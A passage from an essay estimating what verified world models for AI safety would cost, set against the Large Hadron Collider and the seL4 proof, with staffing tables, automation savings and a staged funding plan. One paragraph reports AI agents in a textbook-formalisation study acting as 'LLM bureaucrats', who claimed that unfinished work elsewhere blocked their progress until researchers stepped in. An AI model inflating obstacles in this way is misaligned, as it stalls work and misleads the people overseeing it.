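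Kolly and Segerie reported that Dalrymple expected a sufficient world model to cost less than the Large Hadron Collider, an underground ring of magnets near Geneva. According to CERN, the laboratory that runs it, the collider cost 6.5 billion Swiss francs to build. CERN's article *Cost comparisons* gives a lower figure of 4.6 billion francs, or $4 billion. At the same exchange rate, 6.5 billion francs is about $5.7 billion. Running the collider cost another 1.1 billion francs a year from 2009 to 2012. At that rate, six years of operation would cost about as much as construction.

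Dalrymple's claim allows for a large project. At $250,000 per person per year, employing 1,000 people for a decade would cost $2.5 billion, less than half the cost of the collider.

But very little supports the comparison, and Kolly and Segerie give no calculation for it. CERN published a technical design for the collider in 1995, 13 years before the first beam, whereas nobody has listed what a sufficient world model would have to contain. The spending would also differ, because about two thirds of the collider's cost was materials, while a world model would mostly need skilled people.

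Readers of Kolly and Segerie's post also doubted the comparison. One had discussed the plan with Dalrymple in person and still found it very implausible that a good enough simulation would be as easy as building the collider. Another gave the small example of guaranteeing that a screen shows which programs are really running on a computer. An AI system might exploit an unknown flaw to change the display, so the model may have to cover all the computer's software and hardware, and engineers may have to verify all of it. The reader argued that if verified computers cost much more than ordinary ones, the whole project could not be cheaper than the collider.

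The annex to the post, most of which Dalrymple wrote, sets out a four-stage roadmap. Academic research projects would start in the third quarter of 2023 and projects inside AI companies in the fourth. The companies would formally agree to invest more by 2028 at the latest, and an international consortium would follow by 2029. The roadmap gives no headcount or budget for any stage. In a later review, a co-author of the post wrote that Dalrymple had done far better than expected at raising money and support, but that the early prototypes were missing. Nobody had published even the toy model of Super Mario. He gave the lack of prototypes as his main reason for not recommending such plans to policymakers. A small working example would also have helped with estimating costs, by showing how much labour a model takes.

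Kolly and Segerie point out that the leading AI companies would also have to agree to stop developing larger models for at least a year while the world model was put to use. A year's delay would not appear in any budget, but for companies of their present size it could cost far more than the collider did.

### What the seL4 proof took

The seL4 kernel is a better guide to the labour involved. Its proof took about 20 person-years, according to *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009). Nine of these went on tools and libraries that other projects could use, and 11 on proof work specific to the kernel. Designing and programming the kernel took another 2.2 person-years. The proof is 200,000 lines long and covers 7,500 lines of C code, according to Trustworthy Systems. Klein and colleagues expected a similar proof for another kernel to take six person-years, because the tools now existed.

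At $250,000 per person-year, the original proof cost $5 million, or about $670 per verified line, and a repeat would cost about $200 per line. At these rates, verifying ten million lines of code by hand, fewer than many ordinary computers run, would cost between $2 billion and $6.7 billion. The true figure might be higher, because Klein and colleagues had to show that every part of the kernel preserved properties that held throughout it, and a larger system has more parts that can break them.

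The abstract specification, which describes what the kernel should do, took about four person-months, less than 2 per cent of the effort that went into the proof. In world formalisation, most of the work will probably go into the specification, in finding out how the turbines, cables and operators behave.

Klein and colleagues also recorded how long it took to re-verify the kernel after changing it. A new system call that combined several existing ones took a day to build and less than a week to re-verify. Changing how programs reply to each other's messages affected less than 5 per cent of the code, but re-verification took about a person-year, or 17 per cent of the original proof effort, because the change broke properties that the rest of the proof relied on. A steward should expect similar variation. Adding another battery of a familiar type may require almost no work, while a new type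 of generator that alters how frequency behaves across the grid could affect hundreds of proofs.

### An estimate for one domain and for ten

The figures below are illustrative arithmetic and not anybody's published budget. The formula is

cost = people × years × full cost per person-year + field tests + computing + upkeep.

The full cost of a person-year includes salary, pension, office, equipment and a share of administration. Gerko's gift to the Lean FRO works out at about $330,000 per person-year, and academic researchers usually cost less, so $250,000 is a reasonable middle value.

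A typical FRO, with 25 people working for five years, would then cost about $31 million. It might formalise one bounded domain, such as a regional grid's response to faults. A programme of 300 people working for seven years would cost $525 million and might cover about ten domains of that size. The staff could be divided as follows.

| Role | One domain | Ten domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language and theory | 2 | 20 |
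| Tools | 5 | 45 |
| Writing models and specifications | 10 | 120 |
| Validation | 5 | 75 |
| Management, security, legal work and agreements with data owners | 3 | 40 |
| Total staff | 25 | 300 |
| Staff cost | $31m | $525m |

The larger programme costs about 70 per cent more per domain because the models have to work together, even though the domains share a language and tools. For example, a gas shortage affects power stations, and a power cut stops the pumps in a water network. Ten domains form 45 pairs, and somebody has to check which pairs interact, although many hardly will.

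The next table adds costs other than staff and varies the cost of a person-year from $200,000 to $360,000.

| | One domain | Ten domains |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | $25m to $45m | $420m to $756m |
| Field tests and instruments | $5m to $20m | $50m to $200m |
| Computing | $2m to $10m | $20m to $100m |
| Cost to build | $32m to $75m | $490m to $1,056m |
| Upkeep for ten years | $20m to $54m | $240m to $648m |
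| Total | $52m to $129m | $730m to $1,704m |

The figure for field tests is the least reliable. It would have to cover instruments, engineers' visits and compensation for plant owners who lose output during a test, and a single reluctant owner could raise it a lot. The computing figure is better supported, because Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues spent about $100,000 on AI agents that formalised a 500-page textbook (*Automatic Textbook Formalization*, 2026). The table allows for the equivalent of 20 to 100 such books per domain.

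The upkeep estimate is based on 10 to 15 of the 25 people staying on after the building phase, or 120 to 180 of the 300. The number is this high because validation would continue and the grid would keep changing. Over a decade, upkeep could cost more than the original staff did. A funder who pays only for the building phase would therefore cover perhaps half of what a utility needs.

On these assumptions, building ten domains and maintaining them for a decade would cost between 13 and 30 per cent of the cost of building the collider. If each domain cost the same to build, the collider's construction budget would cover between 55 and 115 of them. Dalrymple's belief is therefore plausible if a few dozen bounded domains are enough. It is hard to defend if the model must include much of the biosphere and human society, partly because 100 domains form 4,950 pairs.

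### What automation changes

If a share s of the cost becomes k times cheaper, the total falls by

s × (1 − 1/k).

Writing models and specifications accounts for 40 per cent of the staff cost in the estimate above. If AI makes this work ten times cheaper, the staff cost for one domain falls by 36 per cent (0.4 × 0.9), from $31 million to $20 million. Even if the work became free, the saving would be only 40 per cent.

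The best evidence that a large saving is possible comes from Gloeckle and colleagues, who used about 30,000 agents based on Claude Opus 4.5 to formalise a graduate textbook on algebraic combinatorics. The agents worked on a shared code base like a human software team. Some wrote definitions and statements, others wrote proofs, and others reviewed the results before adding them to the main version. In a week they produced 130,000 lines of Lean and formalised all 340 of the definitions and main results that the researchers had set as targets.

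Gloeckle and colleagues think the run cost about as much as a team of human experts, or somewhat less, so it saved a lot of time but little or no money. They expect the same models could do the work for a third to a tenth of the price, since about half of the input they paid for went to agents whose work was lost when the researchers restarted the system. Models have improved since then, so a tenfold saving on drafting seems realistic.

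They estimate that the shared foundations of modern mathematics fill between 1,000 and 10,000 textbooks. At $100,000 each, formalising all of them would cost between $100 million and $1 billion, much less than the collider. But Gloeckle and colleagues chose a book with complete proofs and few outside dependencies. Engineering manuals rarely contain proofs, and they may describe machines that have since been modified.

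Applied fields are starting to catch up. *EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026) describes a library of 20 fully formalised papers on subjects such as auctions and school admissions, with nearly a million lines of Lean, none of which Garg wrote himself. The AI work for the first 13 papers would have cost about $16,000 at list prices, or roughly $1,000 per paper. The papers model how people bid or choose, so they are closer to world models than combinatorics is, but Lean cannot check whether people behave as the papers assume.

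#### Checking is still expensive

In all this work, people still have to check whether the formal statement means what the author intended. Garg calls this check the key bottleneck. He built a screen that shows each original statement beside its translation, but people have made little use of it, and another AI system does most of the checking. He admits that he could not easily tell whether his library's definition of one standard algorithm was right. *From Lecture Notes to Lean* (2026), which formalises a probability textbook, found that human judgement was needed even to decide whether to correct an apparent error in the book.

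Careful checking is expensive. For *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026), experts spent about six person-months guiding AI agents through a logic textbook. They raised more than 600 issues and rewrote roughly 30 per cent of the major definitions, implicit assumptions and core theorems. At $250,000 per person-year, their time cost about $125,000, which is more than Gloeckle and colleagues spent on computing for a different book.

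Gloeckle and colleagues checked only a sample of the statements themselves, and their agents' mistakes show the risk. The book takes five pages to define one operation on tables of numbers. Two groups of agents defined it separately, and both got it wrong. Agents then proved the theorems that happened to be true under a faulty definition. When a theorem was false, they left comments and counterexamples but did not trace the problem to the definition. When the researchers told agents to document obstacles carefully, some became what the paper calls "LLM bureaucrats", who explained at length why an unfinished task elsewhere kept them from making progress. The researchers had to step in several times to establish what was blocking the work.

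The faulty definitions were detectable because they made some proofs impossible. A wrong number in a world model may cause no such failure, so experts have to check more of the model. If expert review makes up a quarter of the cost of writing models and does not get cheaper, the saving on staff falls from 36 to 27 per cent.

Proofs about real systems may also take longer to automate than the mathematical results suggest. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model that a company could run on its own computers. It proved 52 per cent of 660 important theorems from seL4, while the previous best result, on a different selection, was 27 per cent. The theorems it failed to prove may well account for most of the 20 person-years spent on the original proofs. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*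 (2026) gives an example of two reasoning models that recognised a theorem from seL4 but misused one of the project's own proof commands. The newest models would probably do better on both tests.

#### Does validation get cheaper too?

AI systems can clean up recordings, run thousands of simulated faults, write rival models and search for conditions in which a model fails. They can also choose the most informative tests, so engineers need fewer. But they can't shorten 300 days of operation, and a power station's owner still has to agree before anyone varies its output. The next table shows how this affects the staff cost for one domain.

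| What becomes cheaper | Staff cost | Share spent on validation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $31m | 20% |
| Writing models, by a factor of ten | $20m | 31% |
| Writing models and building tools, both by a factor of ten | $14m | 43% |
| The same, with validation staff at half the cost | $11m | 28% |

In the last case, field tests at $5 million to $20 million could cost more than all the staff. The project would then be more like a testing laboratory than a software company, and its founders should hire accordingly.

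Cheaper drafting may not reduce the budget. A team that can write ten times as many models for the same money will be tempted to write them, and each one needs reviewers, recordings and access to a plant. A funder could prevent this by paying only for validated models.

### A staged design

The four kinds of organisation could share the work in stages, and the project would have to meet certain conditions before the next organisation takes over. The years and amounts below are again illustrative.

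1. An ARPA-style programme designs the language in years 1 to 3. About 40 people in competing teams would cost $30 million. Before an FRO takes over, two teams that did not design the language should each model part of a public test grid and connect their models. Two separately written checkers should then accept the same proofs about the combined grid. If this fails, the director should try another language or stop.
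2. An FRO builds dependable tools and the first domain model in years 3 to 7, for $32 million to $75 million. Its five validators should work for a separate body. Before the FRO closes, the model should have passed blind tests and supported an operator's real decision, and outside engineers should have rebuilt it unaided.
3. A foundation becomes the steward. It should open in year 5 with about three people, who would host the library and learn how it works, and take full responsibility in year 8 with 10 to 15. By then it should have promises of at least three years' funding, with no donor providing more than a third.
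4. A consortium standardises the interfaces once three or more organisations regularly exchange models, perhaps from year 6. An existing body could host this work. Members should have a conformance suite before they vote on the text.

A new project could start partway through, because ARIA's £59 million programme is already funding a version of the first stage. If the programme's tools pass the test with the two grid models, they might save the new project two or three years.

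The case for stages is that a funder can stop early. Suppose the language and the first domain each have an even chance of success, the first domain costs $50 million, and expansion to ten domains costs another $500 million. If the funder expands only after both succeed, the expected cost is

$30m + ½ × $50m + ¼ × $500m = $180m.

Committing to everything at the start would cost $580 million.

The drawback of waiting until year 8 to expand is that a project that began in January 2027 would not finish its ten domains until the end of 2040, long after the date Dalrymple's roadmap set for an international consortium. Starting two or three more domains in year 5, before the first is complete, would save time but put more money at risk. That may be worth it if AI continues to improve quickly, particularly for domains whose owners have already agreed to share data.

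### Each handover can fail

Dividing the work into stages also adds risk, because the language has to pass to the FRO, the library to the foundation and the interfaces to the consortium. If each handover has an independent 80 per cent chance of success, the chance that all three succeed is only 51 per cent. Even good research could be lost if the people who understand the checker take other jobs, the new organisation wants a different product, or money runs out between stages, as it nearly did for seL4's developers.

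CERN avoided this problem with the collider because the same permanent laboratory planned, built and ran it. Governments could create a similar institute for world models. It could keep its best engineers for decades and would not have to explain its code to outsiders every few years. But it would be much harder to close if the language turned out to be a mistake, and it might continue for decades, as Cyc did. An institute seems more attractive once one domain has succeeded and governments know what they would be paying for.

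Until then, overlap is probably the best protection. Ten people from the old team could spend a year working in the new one, which would cost $2.5 million per handover. If this raised each handover's chance of success from 80 to 90 per cent, the chance that all three succeed would rise from 51 to 73 per cent. The funder could also hold back a tenth of each organisation's money until the handover has worked. Before the first contract is signed, somebody should agree to keep the library online and readable if a handover fails, so that another team can take it over later.
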